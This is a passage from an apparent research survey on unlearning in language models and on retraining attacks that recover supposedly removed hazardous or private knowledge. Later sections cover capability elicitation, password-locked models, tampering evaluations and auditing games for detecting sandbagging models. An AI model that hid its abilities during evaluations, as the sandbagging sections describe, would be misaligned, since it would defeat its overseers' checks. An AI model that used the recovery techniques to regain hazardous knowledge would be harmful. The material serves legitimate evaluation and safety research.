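The results for the first three methods confirm Deeb and Roger's. On Years, all three models returned to within about 5 points of the original. Most of the treated models had already lost more general ability than Deeb and Roger's 5% limit allows. The biology scores for gradient ascent and NPO were even higher than the original's, which must be partly because the attack teaches the test format. The table gives no score for the original after RTT, so it can't be used to calculate recovery rates as Deeb and Roger define them.

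The last two rows look very different. MLP Breaking changes the outputs of the model's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that many researchers think store facts, until the outputs no longer resemble the originals. Sondej and Yang's CIR restricts these changes. Before each update, it filters out the directions that dominate the model's activations and gradients on the forgotten material, so the unlearning has to act through the remaining directions. Xiao and colleagues' MCU applies a similar filter to the unlearning objective.

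With both filters, the Years score after RTT was 30.9%. The treated models kept at least 98% of their MMLU scores, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain the resistance. The results for CIR without MCU are also useful because Xiao and colleagues didn't invent CIR and were trying to improve on it, so they had no particular reason to make it look good.

The benefit of adding MCU is less certain. The biology selection has 144 questions, and a fifth of them are in V, so the test uses about 29. If the tester marked each answer right or wrong, the sampling error could be as large as 18 points either way. Scoring probabilities and averaging over several passes reduce the noise, but a gap of about 3 points between the last two rows is still weak evidence. Xiao and colleagues also chose MCU's main setting partly for its low score after the attack, which tends to favour the defence, just as Deeb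 and Roger's choice of learning rate favours the attacker. On cybersecurity, combining CIR with a different technique, sharpness-aware minimisation, left an even lower score of 28.5%.

The gains were similarly small on two other models. With both filters, RTT raised Gemma 2 9B's scores on the WMDP questions by 1.9 to 5.1 points. It raised Qwen3-8B's cybersecurity score by 7.4 points and lowered its biology score by 3.4.

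Xiao and colleagues then gave the attacker more help by training the treated Llama to reproduce the original model's activations on T, instead of training it on the answers to T. This attack requires access to the original, so it makes sense only as a diagnosis. After gradient ascent, it raised accuracy on V to 58.6% in cybersecurity and 64.7% in biology, slightly above the original's scores. With MLP Breaking and both filters, accuracy was only 28.7% and 28.0%.

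These are the best results so far for unlearning pretrained facts under RTT, but they don't settle whether the facts are gone. Xiao and colleagues attribute CIR's success to placing changes where relearning on a limited budget reverses them slowly. That would obstruct relearning, but the facts could still be in the weights. For MCU, they argue that even unlimited training on related examples couldn't reliably rebuild the details specific to each forgotten fact. That would be closer to removal, though the argument uses a simplified model of training. Deeb and Roger needed an unusually wide search to defeat RepNoise, and outside testers could try a similarly wide search on models treated with CIR and MCU.

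### A conflicting result on the birthdays

Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, also used RTT to test a new method, KUnBR. KUnBR starts with ordinary gradient difference, then looks for the groups of layers most sensitive to the forgotten material. It puts each selected group back in the original model, freezes everything else, and unlearns again. This is meant to stop other layers from covering up what the selected ones contain.

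The older methods again failed on the pretrained facts. After RTT on Llama 3, four of the five scored between 65.8% and 68.3% on Years, above the original model's 63.2% before any attack, while KUnBR scored 36.0%. But the results on Random Birthdays, where the original model scored 99.3%, conflict with those of Deeb and Roger.

| Method | After unlearning | After RTT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 23.5% | 87.2% |
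| Gradient difference | 64.9% | 80.2% |
| RMU | 36.3% | 88.5% |
| Random incorrect answers | 61.7% | 73.8% |
| NPO | 71.3% | 78.3% |
| KUnBR | 36.9% | 43.9% |

Part of the difference may come from weaker unlearning. Gradient difference and random incorrect answers had left the model with well over 60% accuracy before the attack, which means much of the knowledge wasn't hidden. Weaker unlearning can't explain the gradient ascent result, where accuracy had fallen to about chance and then rose to 87.2%. Guo and colleagues also used an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 and different training settings, and they may have used the earlier version of the dataset, which had duplicate names. Any of these could matter.

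Guo and colleagues measure recovery as the gain from the attack. By that measure, NPO and KUnBR look equally robust on the birthdays because each gained 7 points, but NPO finished at 78.3% and KUnBR at 43.9%. KUnBR's score is still well above the 31.2% that Deeb and Roger's clean reference reached, so KUnBR probably left some of the birthdays in the weights.

Other results also suggest that KUnBR's removal is incomplete. After KUnBR was applied to Zephyr, RTT raised the model's WMDP score from 23.6% to 42.7%, compared with 59.2% for the original model. KUnBR's success also depended on how many groups of layers it used and how many it selected. In 12 combinations tested on Years, accuracy after the attack ranged from 15.2% to 50.0%.

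Some of these scores are suspiciously low. On the MMLU facts, the KUnBR model scored 16.5% before the attack, well below the 25% expected from guessing. A model with no information about the right answers couldn't systematically avoid them. The score may reflect a harmless habit, such as favouring one letter that was rarely correct. Otherwise, under the mutual-information definition, it is evidence that the answers were still in the weights, because anyone could do better than guessing by ruling out the model's choice.

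A small independent experiment with TOFU included the clean reference that most of these tests lack. The researcher took versions of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 that had unlearned 20 invented authors, retrained them on two of the authors, and tested them on the other 18. The average probability of the right answers rose from 21% to 46% after NPO, and from 0.1% to 26% after RMU. In the clean reference, the same training left the average at about 9%, slightly lower than before. The NPO model had already lost about two-fifths of its general usefulness, and the experiment covered only one small model. Still, it shows that facts added by fine-tuning can come back even when the attacker never sees them, so being added that way doesn't by itself explain why the birthdays were so hard to recover.

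Few unlearning methods resist retraining. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) reports hundreds of small experiments with methods ranging from editing the model directly to blocking weight updates during relearning. Almost all of them raised the model's error on the forgotten material, but relearning typically brought the material back immediately.

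## Why can other data bring forgotten material back?

Retraining can restore forgotten material even when the training text contains none of it. Hu and colleagues call this benign relearning, because the text is harmless and often public. An attacker therefore doesn't need a copy of what the developer removed, which matters most for private records that outsiders can't obtain.

The most likely explanation is that unlearning often hides many facts in the same way. Training on other data can then undo the change for all of them, including facts that don't appear in that data.

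### Recovery from public text

Hu and colleagues ran one set of tests on WMDP, using Zephyr and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They picked 15 questions that the treated model could no longer answer, found public articles related to each, and had GPT-4 write paragraphs of general background. After one or two training passes over this kind of text, the model answered 70 WMDP questions without seeing the multiple-choice options. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10. A model treated with gradient ascent averaged 1.27 before the attack and 6.2 after it.

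In another version of the test, unlearning updated only LoRA adapters on Zephyr. The original model scored 5.92. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO each lowered the score below 1.7, and the attack brought all three scores back up to between 5.08 and 5.2.

To test memorised text, Hu and colleagues used eight paragraphs of a Harry Potter novel and retrained the model on general descriptions of the characters. They gave the model the first half of each of 15 80-word passages and compared its continuations with the novel's. They scored the similarity from 0 to 1 using ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. The attack raised the score substantially, especially after gradient ascent and NPO. A model can still leak memorised text when its score is low. In one case that counted as a failure, it continued with fragments from a different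 part of the memorised excerpt.

In two other experiments, the attacker had part of the forget set but no sentence containing certain words. One experiment used TOFU and excluded sentences containing the titles of invented authors' books. The other used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that had unlearned the Harry Potter books. The attacker retrained it on text from one of the books, without the sentences that mentioned "Hermione" or "Granger". When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model answered "Emily" before retraining and "Hermione Granger" after 400 steps.

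But after 1,600 steps, it answered "Dolores Umbridge". In the TOFU experiment, the attack also worked less well beyond about 40 steps. One model named a missing book correctly after 30 steps, but after 48 it gave an invented title that began like the one in the training text. A tester who checks only the end of a long run can miss an earlier recovery. In both experiments, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time after brief unlearning and less often after longer unlearning.

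### Did the attack text contain the answers?

Hu and colleagues checked some of their attack texts by training a clean reference model on them. In the TOFU test, the reference model named none of the missing books, whereas a treated model named them 40% of the time after 30 steps. In the test with memorised passages, the reference model's ROUGE-L score was 0.145 before training on the character descriptions and 0.141 afterwards, so the descriptions had not taught it the novel's wording.

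The TOFU reference model isn't a perfect match for the treated model, because it hadn't learned the other invented authors either. But knowing those authors would hardly help a model guess a title such as "Le Petit Sultan".

The evidence from WMDP is weaker. Any ordinary language model has already learned some biology, so there was no model without that knowledge to compare against. GPT-4 saw the test questions when it wrote the background text, though it was told to leave out the answers. A language model then filtered out passages that gave the answers anyway, but it may have missed some. Still, the text covered 15 questions and the test had 70, so a few leaked answers could not easily bring the average score so close to the original model's.

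GPT-4's ratings of written answers can also disagree with multiple-choice accuracy. After RMU, Zephyr's multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP fell from 51.8% to 30.9%, and benign relearning raised it to 48.1%. Relearning barely changed the rating of its written answers, from 1.89 to 2.24, because the model mostly repeated a single token. When Hu and colleagues reset the layer that RMU had disturbed before retraining the model, the rating reached 4.84. Apparently, much of what the model needed to write relevant answers had survived RMU, but the disturbed layer had kept the model from using it.

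### Does the subject matter, or the form?

Some harmless texts bring back much more forgotten material than others. Hu and colleagues compared several by retraining a model that had been made to forget with gradient ascent, then testing it on WMDP multiple-choice questions. The model scored 24.7% before retraining, 47.8% after retraining on relevant background in English, 43.8% after relevant background in German, and 25.1% after gibberish. This suggests that the attack text must be on a subject close to the forgotten one.

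*Rethinking Benign Relearning* disputes this explanation and argues that the form of the text matters more. It first re-examines BLUR, a 2025 benchmark that sorts attack texts by relevance. For questions about Harry Potter, the most relevant text describes the characters, the next is about wizards and magic in general, and the least relevant is "Lorem ipsum" filler. In BLUR's tests, more relevant texts recovered more of the forgotten material. But the texts differed in length and the model was trained for one pass over each, so longer texts produced more weight updates.

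The re-test gave every text the same number of training steps and reported the best score at any step. Most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, even the filler worked about as well as the character descriptions. Reporting the best of many scores can make a weak attack look stronger, because some scores will be high by chance, but every text had the same number of chances. Hu and colleagues also trained for a fixed number of passes, so the objection about length may apply to their comparison with gibberish too.

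The main experiment in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* tests the effects of subject and form separately. A Llama 2 model learned about all 200 TOFU authors and then unlearned ten of them. The test questions gave an author's place and date of birth and asked for the author's full name. One attack text contained other questions about the unlearned authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions in the same form as the test, asking for full names, but about authors the model was meant to remember.

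The study measures how similar two sentences are in form by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sentence, and subtracting the result from 1. "Cat" and "cart" differ by one edit, so their similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The questions about other authors' names had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for the questions about the forgotten authors.

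After 50 steps of gradient ascent, even long training on other facts about the forgotten authors restored none of their names, but a few steps of training on other authors' names brought the forgotten names back. The first result is surprising because the training text contains the missing names. For example, one question is where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. But this trains the model to produce the birthplace from the name, while the test requires it to produce the name from the birthplace.

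### Three results that seem to conflict

Other experiments complicate both explanations. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples could restore most of the hazardous knowledge that RMU had seemed to remove. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* cites this work as evidence that even text on an unrelated topic can bring knowledge back.

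*Beyond Forgetting* adapts the same attacks to Zephyr models that had unlearned biology and cybersecurity together. The unlearning shifts the model's internal activations on forget-set text in a fixed direction, which can be random or represent a concept such as truthfulness. With a random direction, training on five cybersecurity documents brought back the biology knowledge, but training on Wikipedia articles did not. Cybersecurity documents can hardly teach a model biology, so the knowledge must have been there already.

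| Study | Attack text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | Ten unrelated examples | Most of the hazardous knowledge recovered after RMU |
| *Beyond Forgetting* | Five documents from the cybersecurity forget set | Biology score rose from 26.8% to 58.1% |
| *Beyond Forgetting* | Wikipedia articles | No recovery |
| *Rethinking Benign Relearning* | Other facts about the forgotten authors | No names recovered after 50 steps of gradient ascent |
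| *Rethinking Benign Relearning* | Names of other authors | Forgotten names recovered within a few steps |

"Unrelated" means something different in each experiment. The examples used by Łucki and colleagues carried little information about the answers, but they may still have resembled the test in other ways. The cybersecurity documents covered a different subject from the biology questions, but the same unlearning run had targeted both. The questions about other authors concerned different people but had the same form as the test.

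A more important difference is that the Wikipedia articles came from the same collection as the retain set in *Beyond Forgetting*. The unlearning had therefore trained the model to keep processing such text normally, so further training on it had little to repair. Gradient ascent has no retain set, so it may well have damaged the model's ability to name any author. If so, training on the remembered authors would have repaired an ability that the model also needed to name the forgotten ones.

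The tests differed too. Both Łucki and colleagues and *Beyond Forgetting* counted correct multiple-choice answers. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* required the author's exact full name in a written answer, which a model can't get right by guessing.

Neither subject nor form explains every result. German background text shares few sequences of letters with English questions, yet it worked almost as well as English text. But form seemed to matter a great deal when Hu and colleagues made a model memorise and then unlearn lists of names in which "Mark" often followed "Anthony", and tested whether retraining brought the pair back. English text ending in "Anthony" did so 100% of the time, while Japanese text ending in "Anthony" did so 9% of the time, the same as gibberish. Lists of English women's names, which contain neither "Anthony" nor "Mark", brought the pair back 20% of the time.

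A better general explanation is that the attack text must make the model use whatever the unlearning changed. That could be a way of answering questions, a set of activations for technical subjects, or the habit of continuing a list of names.

### How training on one fact affects another

The calculation behind the SEAM defence also shows how training on one text can bring back another. Let S be the data the attacker trains on and V the forgotten material in the test. Let L_S and L_V be the model's losses, or errors, on S and V, with gradients g_S and g_V.

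A training step of size η on S changes the weights from w to w − ηg_S. For a small step, the loss on V becomes

L_V(w − ηg_S) ≈ L_V(w) − η(g_V · g_S)

A retraining attack works when the gradients are aligned (g_V · g_S is positive), because a training step on S then lowers the loss on V. If the gradients are perpendicular, the step has no first-order effect on the loss on V. SEAM makes the dot product negative, so that harmful training damages a model's general ability.

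The approximation ignores the way the gradient changes during the step. Suppose that g_V changes by at most β for each unit of distance the weights move. Then

L_V(w − ηg_S) ≤ L_V(w) − η(g_V · g_S) + ½βη²|g_S|²

The last term is the smoothness correction. The loss on V must fall if the step is smaller than 2(g_V · g_S) / (β|g_S|²). For example, if the dot product is 0.1, g_S has length 1 and β is 10, any step below 0.02 lowers the loss. A step of 0.01 lowers it by at least 0.0005. With a step of 0.05, the correction could be as large as 0.0125, which is more than the first-order decrease of 0.005, so the loss might rise.

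*Rethinking Benign Relearning* reports that in the treated model, the gradients for name questions about other authors aligned strongly with those for the forgotten names, as this calculation would suggest.

The calculation explains why a score changes, but aligned gradients don't prove that the model remembers V. They also occur when S contains clues from which any model could learn V. In the knowledge graphs studied by Fazel and colleagues, even the clean reference improved on the forgotten facts during further training.

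### A toy model of hidden facts

A simplified model makes the difference between hiding facts and removing them easier to see. Each fact has its own stored strength, m. All the facts share an offset, h, which makes the language model more or less likely to give any of them. A fact's score is m + h, and the language model answers correctly if the score is above zero.

At first, m is 2 and h is 0, so the score is 2. Unlearning then lowers h to −3, which brings the score down to −1. The fact seems to be gone, although its stored strength, m, is still 2. An attacker then trains the model on other facts, which raises h to −0.5. The score for the original fact rises to 1.5, and the model answers correctly again, even though the attacker never trained it on that fact. If unlearning had also erased the fact by reducing m to 0, the same attack would leave the score at −0.5, still too low for a correct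 answer.

| Stage | Hidden by the shared offset | Erased | Hidden by its own offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| After unlearning | 2 − 3 = −1 | 0 − 3 = −3 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| After training on other facts | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 2 − 3 = −1 |

The hidden fact and the erased fact both gain 2.5 points, because the attack raises the same offset. In both cases the gradients of the trained and untrained facts align. Only the final scores differ, by exactly the stored strength that unlearning removed from the erased fact but not from the hidden one.

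The shared offset also explains why the attack can raise the scores of untouched facts by more than the amount of training would suggest. Suppose the attacker trains on ten facts that all start with a score of −1. Each fact pushes up h and its own m, so with the same learning rate for all the numbers, h rises ten times as far as any single m. When h has risen by 2.5, each m has risen by only 0.25. The trained facts then score 1.75, and the facts that the attacker never used score 1.5.

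Longer unlearning can make an attack with a fixed amount of retraining fail without removing anything. If unlearning had pushed h down to −6, raising h by 2.5 would leave the hidden fact at −1.5, so the attack would fail even though m was still 2. This could be one reason Hu and colleagues recovered less from models that had gone through more unlearning.

Their experiment with lists of names is also consistent with a stored strength that the attack doesn't change. They varied how often the pair "Anthony Mark" appeared in the original training data, then unlearned the lists until the model no longer produced the pair. In the attack, they trained the model on the beginnings of the lists, which included "Anthony" but stopped before "Mark". The table shows how often "Anthony Mark" came back.

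| Length of the attack | 1 appearance | 3 appearances | 5 appearances | 7 appearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 steps | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 steps | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

The pair returned sooner when the model had originally learned it better. As the model's loss on "Anthony" fell, its loss on "Mark" fell too, although the retraining text did not contain "Mark". A pretrained model that had never seen the lists produced the pair 0% of the time after the same training. Hu and colleagues conclude that ordinary unlearning lowers the probability of each token in a text but leaves the associations between tokens in place.

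In the first column of results, the model had seen the pair once, and the attack recovered nothing. That could mean the pair was gone, but it could equally mean the association had always been too weak to show.

### When each fact has its own offset

The test works only if the trained and tested facts share an offset. In the last column of the toy model's table, each fact has its own offset. Training on other facts raises their offsets but leaves the tested fact's offset at −3, so the tested fact's score stays at −1. Because the gradients are perpendicular, no amount of training on the other facts would help. The tester would record a failed attack, even though the fact is stored as strongly as before.

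Deeb and Roger described this limit on retraining on T, in which each fact is hidden separately. Real models probably fall somewhere in between, with each offset covering a group of facts. The attack then works if the training text includes something from the same group as the forgotten fact. On this view, the names of TOFU authors formed one group because the questions asked for them in the same way. Biology and cybersecurity also formed a group, because *Beyond Forgetting* unlearned them with the same direction.

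That study provides fairly direct evidence of a shared offset. One of its attacks does no training, but removes the direction in which the treated model's activations differ, on average, from the original's. When the researchers calculated this direction from biology text alone, removing it restored biology scores to at least 62.5% in all four models whose unlearning had added a direction, compared with 63.9% for the original. It also raised their cybersecurity scores from 25–27% to 40–42%, close to the original's 43.3%, which shows that a single direction was hiding most of what the models knew about both subjects.

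The same four models reacted very differently to retraining on five biology documents. The model treated with a random direction rose from 26.8% to 59.0% on biology, while the one treated with a direction for truthfulness fell from 29.7% to 25.3% and lost 7.5 points on MMLU. Removing the shared direction raised the second model's biology score to 62.8%, so almost all of its knowledge was still there, though the retraining attack alone might suggest otherwise. Larger attacks using forget-set documents or related texts did recover the knowledge, and the researchers accept that their methods may only mask it.

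Varying the forget set could make such shared changes less likely. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* proposes rewriting the forget-set questions in many different forms before unlearning, so that suppressing one form of question isn't enough. In its tests, this reduced benign relearning, made forgetting faster and did less harm to general performance. The facts may be gone, or they may still be in the model, suppressed by several offsets that one attack text can't undo together. To distinguish these cases, a tester should also attack with texts in several forms. Fazel and colleagues point out that this defence isn't available for knowledge graphs, whose facts have a fixed form that can't be paraphrased.

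### Can completely unrelated training help?

Older research on neural networks suggests that the attack text may not need to have anything in common with the forgotten material. In *Unicycling Helps Your French*, Harvey and Stone (1996) found that when a network recalls a set of associations imperfectly, training it on a new, unrelated set can often improve its recall of the old ones. They attributed this to the very large number of dimensions in which a network's weights can move.

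A simple version of the geometry goes as follows. Let w₀ be the original weights, and suppose forgetting has moved them by d. Training on an unrelated task pulls them towards w₀ + n, a nearby point where the network does the new task well. With a great many weights, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. After the weights have covered a fraction t of the distance, their squared distance from w₀ is therefore about

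(1 − t)²|d|² + t²|n|²

At first the weights get closer to w₀, because undoing the damage reduces the distance faster than moving in the new direction increases it. If d and n are equally long, the weights are 29% closer to w₀ halfway along the path and back at the original distance by the end. So unrelated training could help for a while and then stop helping. Whether it restores a particular memory depends on more than distance, since two sets of weights equally far from w₀ can behave very differently.

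*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studies networks that learn logical clauses and finds that fine-tuning on unrelated clauses could bring back an erased one. It considers two explanations. Fine-tuning may have disturbed the weights more or less at random, and this was enough to make the erased clause recognisable again. Alternatively, the clauses might share representations, so that training on some of them reversed the changes that the erasure had made to the weights.

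To decide between the two explanations, the researchers measured how much of the weight change during fine-tuning ran parallel to the change made by erasure. The fraction was close to 1 for every kind of fine-tuning they tried, so the weights were mostly moving back the way they had come. This favours shared representations, because movement towards an unrelated solution would also have included a large change in other directions. These networks are very different from language models, so the result supports the shared-offset explanation but doesn't prove that it holds for language models.

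In language models, the effect of retraining on truly unrelated text varies. Gibberish barely raised WMDP scores and only slightly helped bring back the pair "Anthony Mark", but the filler text in the Harry Potter re-test worked as well as the other two texts. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that all three were about equally similar in form to the test questions, which may explain the result. But the similarity score counts matching characters, and it isn't obvious why those would affect a model that has learned to process words and meanings.

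### How far does the first-order explanation go?

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) apply similar mathematics to safety training. They calculate how a small fine-tuning step changes the probability that a model gives an acceptable response, rather than how it changes the loss on one fact. Their formula divides the change into a pull from the new training data and a rebound that depends on the model's current behaviour. The rebound should be stronger when earlier training has taught the model a narrow range of responses.

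Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B to answer harmful requests safely, then fine-tuned them on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions unrelated to safety. The models became less safe again. Among models that started out equally safe, those that had learned from less varied examples deteriorated faster. Huang and colleagues suggest that their theory could also explain benign relearning, but they call it only a candidate explanation.

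Like the simpler calculation with two gradients, the theory describes one small step and leaves out effects proportional to η², whereas a retraining attack may take hundreds of steps. To apply it to longer runs, Huang and colleagues assume that the pattern of interactions between gradients stays roughly the same. They expect this to hold for supervised fine-tuning on limited data, but say it is unclear whether it would at industrial scale. They haven't extended the full theory to preference-based methods, which include much of modern safety training and resemble unlearning methods such as NPO.

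They also cannot measure the pull and the rebound in a large model, because both depend on probabilities over an enormous number of possible responses. Their experiments therefore test whether models change in the predicted direction, but not by the predicted amount. Similarly, the toy model can explain why a hidden fact might return, but nobody can read m and h from a language model's weights.

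## How does retraining measure hidden capability?

RTT works for independent facts but not for skills, because practice on some problems improves performance on the rest. To find out whether a model is hiding a skill, evaluators measure how much training it needs to perform well. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of coding problems, and 65% after training on four worked solutions. A comparable model that really is weak at coding goes from 20% to 24% after the same training. Four solutions were too few to teach the second model to code, so most of the first model's gain probably came from an ability it already had. Researchers describe such training as eliciting a capability rather than teaching it.

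The inference depends on what the retrained model is compared with. Training a reference model without the skill is usually impractical if the skill is learned in pretraining, so evaluators may have to use a much smaller model. A smaller model may learn less from any four examples, whatever the subject, so a gap between the two may reflect size rather than hidden capability.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains why the distinction between eliciting a latent capability and teaching a new one matters for safety. People with few resources may be able to elicit a latent capability with little data and computing power, while teaching a new one takes more information and is a higher, more predictable barrier. At first, a model that hides an ability can score exactly as badly as one that lacks it, and accuracy can rise with more training data in both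 cases.

### Models locked with a password

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to test elicitation on models in which researchers have hidden an ability themselves. The paper defines a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt makes it perform the task well. A reasonable prompt doesn't supply the capability itself. For translating single French words, it could tell the model to act as a professional translator, but it couldn't include a French dictionary. A capability is hidden from evaluators who don't know a prompt that works.

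To build a locked model, Greenblatt and colleagues collected strong and weak answers to the same problems. They fine-tuned a model to give strong answers when the prompt contained the correct password and weak ones when the password was wrong or missing. In the coding experiments, a 7-billion-parameter Deepseek model learned to imitate the much worse Pythia 1B whenever the password was missing. Experimenters can use the password to confirm that the model still has the ability, and its score with the password serves as a target for the attack.

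Greenblatt and colleagues then trained the locked model on correct answers without using the password. On coding and mathematics, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations. They suggest this is because a one-letter answer gives the model less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

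On a fourth task, explaining the mistake in a piece of code, training on reference explanations raised the score quickly, but it stopped well short of the score with the password. The model probably couldn't imitate those explanations well. When the demonstrations came instead from the strong model that the locked one had learned to copy, the gap almost closed. An evaluator who had only the reference explanations would have underestimated the model, however many they used.

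Training on demonstrations from one branch of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and the effect often carried over between MMLU subjects and between coding and mathematics. This happened even when each area had its own password, though those locks were weaker to begin with.

### When good demonstrations are missing

If a model is better than the available experts, nobody can write demonstrations at its level. Greenblatt and colleagues imitated this situation by training locked models on answers from Llama 7B, which were often wrong. The locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their performance with the password, and more demonstrations didn't help. They point out that this limitation weakens some real evaluations, such as one in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

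Reinforcement learning is an alternative when evaluators can recognise a good answer but can't write one. The model tries the problems itself, and training reinforces its successes. In one version, the locked model produced 640 solutions per round and then trained on 64 of the best, for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the hidden performance on coding and on explaining mistakes. It worked much less well on mathematics, because the model was imitating Pythia 1B, which is so bad at mathematics that training had few correct solutions to reinforce. Starting with a few mediocre demonstrations helped.

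*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that training without outside labels can match or exceed training with human supervision on a variety of tasks. The gains are hard to attribute to teaching because nobody gave the model the right answers, although it may still have learned what kind of answer the task called for.

All these locks came from fine-tuning, which may be easy to reverse. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained some tiny models from scratch with the lock already in their training data. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many demonstrations, but still only a few. A more serious problem is that, in the main experiments, they had specifically trained the locked models to do the tasks well when given the password. An ability that a model picked up incidentally in pretraining may be much harder to bring out.

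### Why so little training can be enough

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, looked inside small networks to see what fine-tuning had changed. In one experiment, they took a network that had learned to count the letter "a" in a string and fine-tuned it to count "b". Some of the fine-tuning strings contained exactly one more "b" than "a", so the network could get those right by counting "a" as before and adding one. Jain and colleagues call such a minimal change on top of an existing skill a wrapper. When the fine-tuning used a low learning rate, they could restore much of the network's ability to count "a" by removing just 5 to 15 neurons.

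They also trained the networks to count "a" again. When pretraining had included plenty of practice with both letters, the old skill returned within 100 to 1,000 steps. When "b" had been rare in pretraining, it took about 3,000. That was only about a third fewer than the 4,500 steps needed by a comparison network that had first learned to count "b", which learned to count "a" only at the higher of two learning rates. Fine-tuning at the higher rate could also change the original skill more deeply, so not all fine-tuning is superficial.

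Jain and colleagues then repeated the test with small language models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The control was a model pretrained only on stories without twists. Two of the six fine-tuned models started retraining at the same level as the control.

| Training steps | First treated model | Second treated model | Control |
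|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% | 81% |

The table shows the share of stories with a twist. The treated models were ahead early on, but the control had caught up by the end. Every percentage matches a whole number of sixteenths, which suggests each may come from only 16 stories. If so, sampling error could be as large as 24 points either way. The models' errors on stories with twists are better evidence. These errors fell sharply in the treated models within 30 to 300 steps, to a level the control never reached.

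### Tampering to find what prompts miss

An evaluator who tests a model with prompts finds only the worst behaviour those prompts produce. Another prompt might produce something worse, and nobody can try them all. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) proposes also changing the model's weights or activations, even when real users will have access only to prompts. Engineers similarly test a structure under heavier loads than it should ever carry.

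Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to make 64 versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and added one published model treated with TAR. They attacked all 65 models with five prompt-based methods and six kinds of tampering. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions for the original model and four of the treated ones. ELM (erasure of language memory) and RR (representation rerouting) are two more unlearning methods.

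| Model | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MMLU before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 64% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 59% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 59% |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 61% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 54% |

After RR, fine-tuning restored most of the knowledge within 16 steps, using at most 128 examples. An evaluator who used only prompts would have concluded that RR had removed nearly all of it. TAR again resisted fine-tuning best, but the model treated with it struggled to write fluently.

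For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points. The fine-tuning data included biology papers, so a long attack could have taught the model something, but one step is very unlikely to have taught it enough to raise the score that much.

The better of two types of fine-tuning attack did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. As a harder test, the UK AI Security Institute contributed a private prompt attack that most of the authors couldn't see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. The success of tampering also helped predict how vulnerable a model would be to the prompt attack that worked best against it. Adding tampering results to those of other prompt attacks raised the correlation between predicted and actual scores from 0.77 to 0.83.

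This makes fine-tuning a useful cautious estimate of what prompts could achieve, but not a guaranteed upper limit. The private attack did better on five models, and on the original Llama the best prompt attack beat every kind of tampering. All the treated models came from one base model. WMDP mostly measures knowledge, so it's less clear that the relationship holds for skills such as writing software.

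### Models that underperform on purpose

Sandbagging means concealing an ability during an evaluation. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether evaluators could detect it. One team prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 that did worse on some tasks without the password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. A second team had to find the sandbagging models without knowing how any of the five had been trained.

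After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations, the second team had classified only one of the five models correctly. Cedar had learned to imitate the answers of an actual weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. For each task, they fine-tuned a model repeatedly on one correct demonstration by Claude and kept the pass with the best score. Cedar improved so much on the tasks where it was sandbagging that the team confidently identified it.

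The team still got only two of the five right. They still suspected Baobab, a harmless model that had gained 10 points on difficult science questions. A reference model that they knew to be honest also gained 10 points on a different test. Keeping the best of many passes may explain part of these gains. On noughts and crosses, nearly every model approached a perfect score after seeing one winning game, because the computer opponent always played the same way and the model could repeat the winning moves. A single example can therefore be enough to teach a narrow task.

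Retraining failed on Oak for a different reason. Oak underperformed only on a set of hacking challenges that required software tools, and the team ran out of time to set up training for those. They trained it on two other tasks and saw no improvement on the challenges. With Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, training on a science question had raised the score on the same challenges by 17 points. Greenblatt and colleagues had also found that unlocking spread from one area to another, but their models were locked in the area used for training. Oak wasn't sandbagging on the two other tasks, so there was probably no lock for that training to undo.

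When Taylor and colleagues later trained Oak on one demonstration of the right task, its score rose by about 35 points. They advise developers to use such training to remove possible sandbagging, even if developers can't prove it was there. They also warn that hidden capabilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from a model that sandbags without having been trained to.

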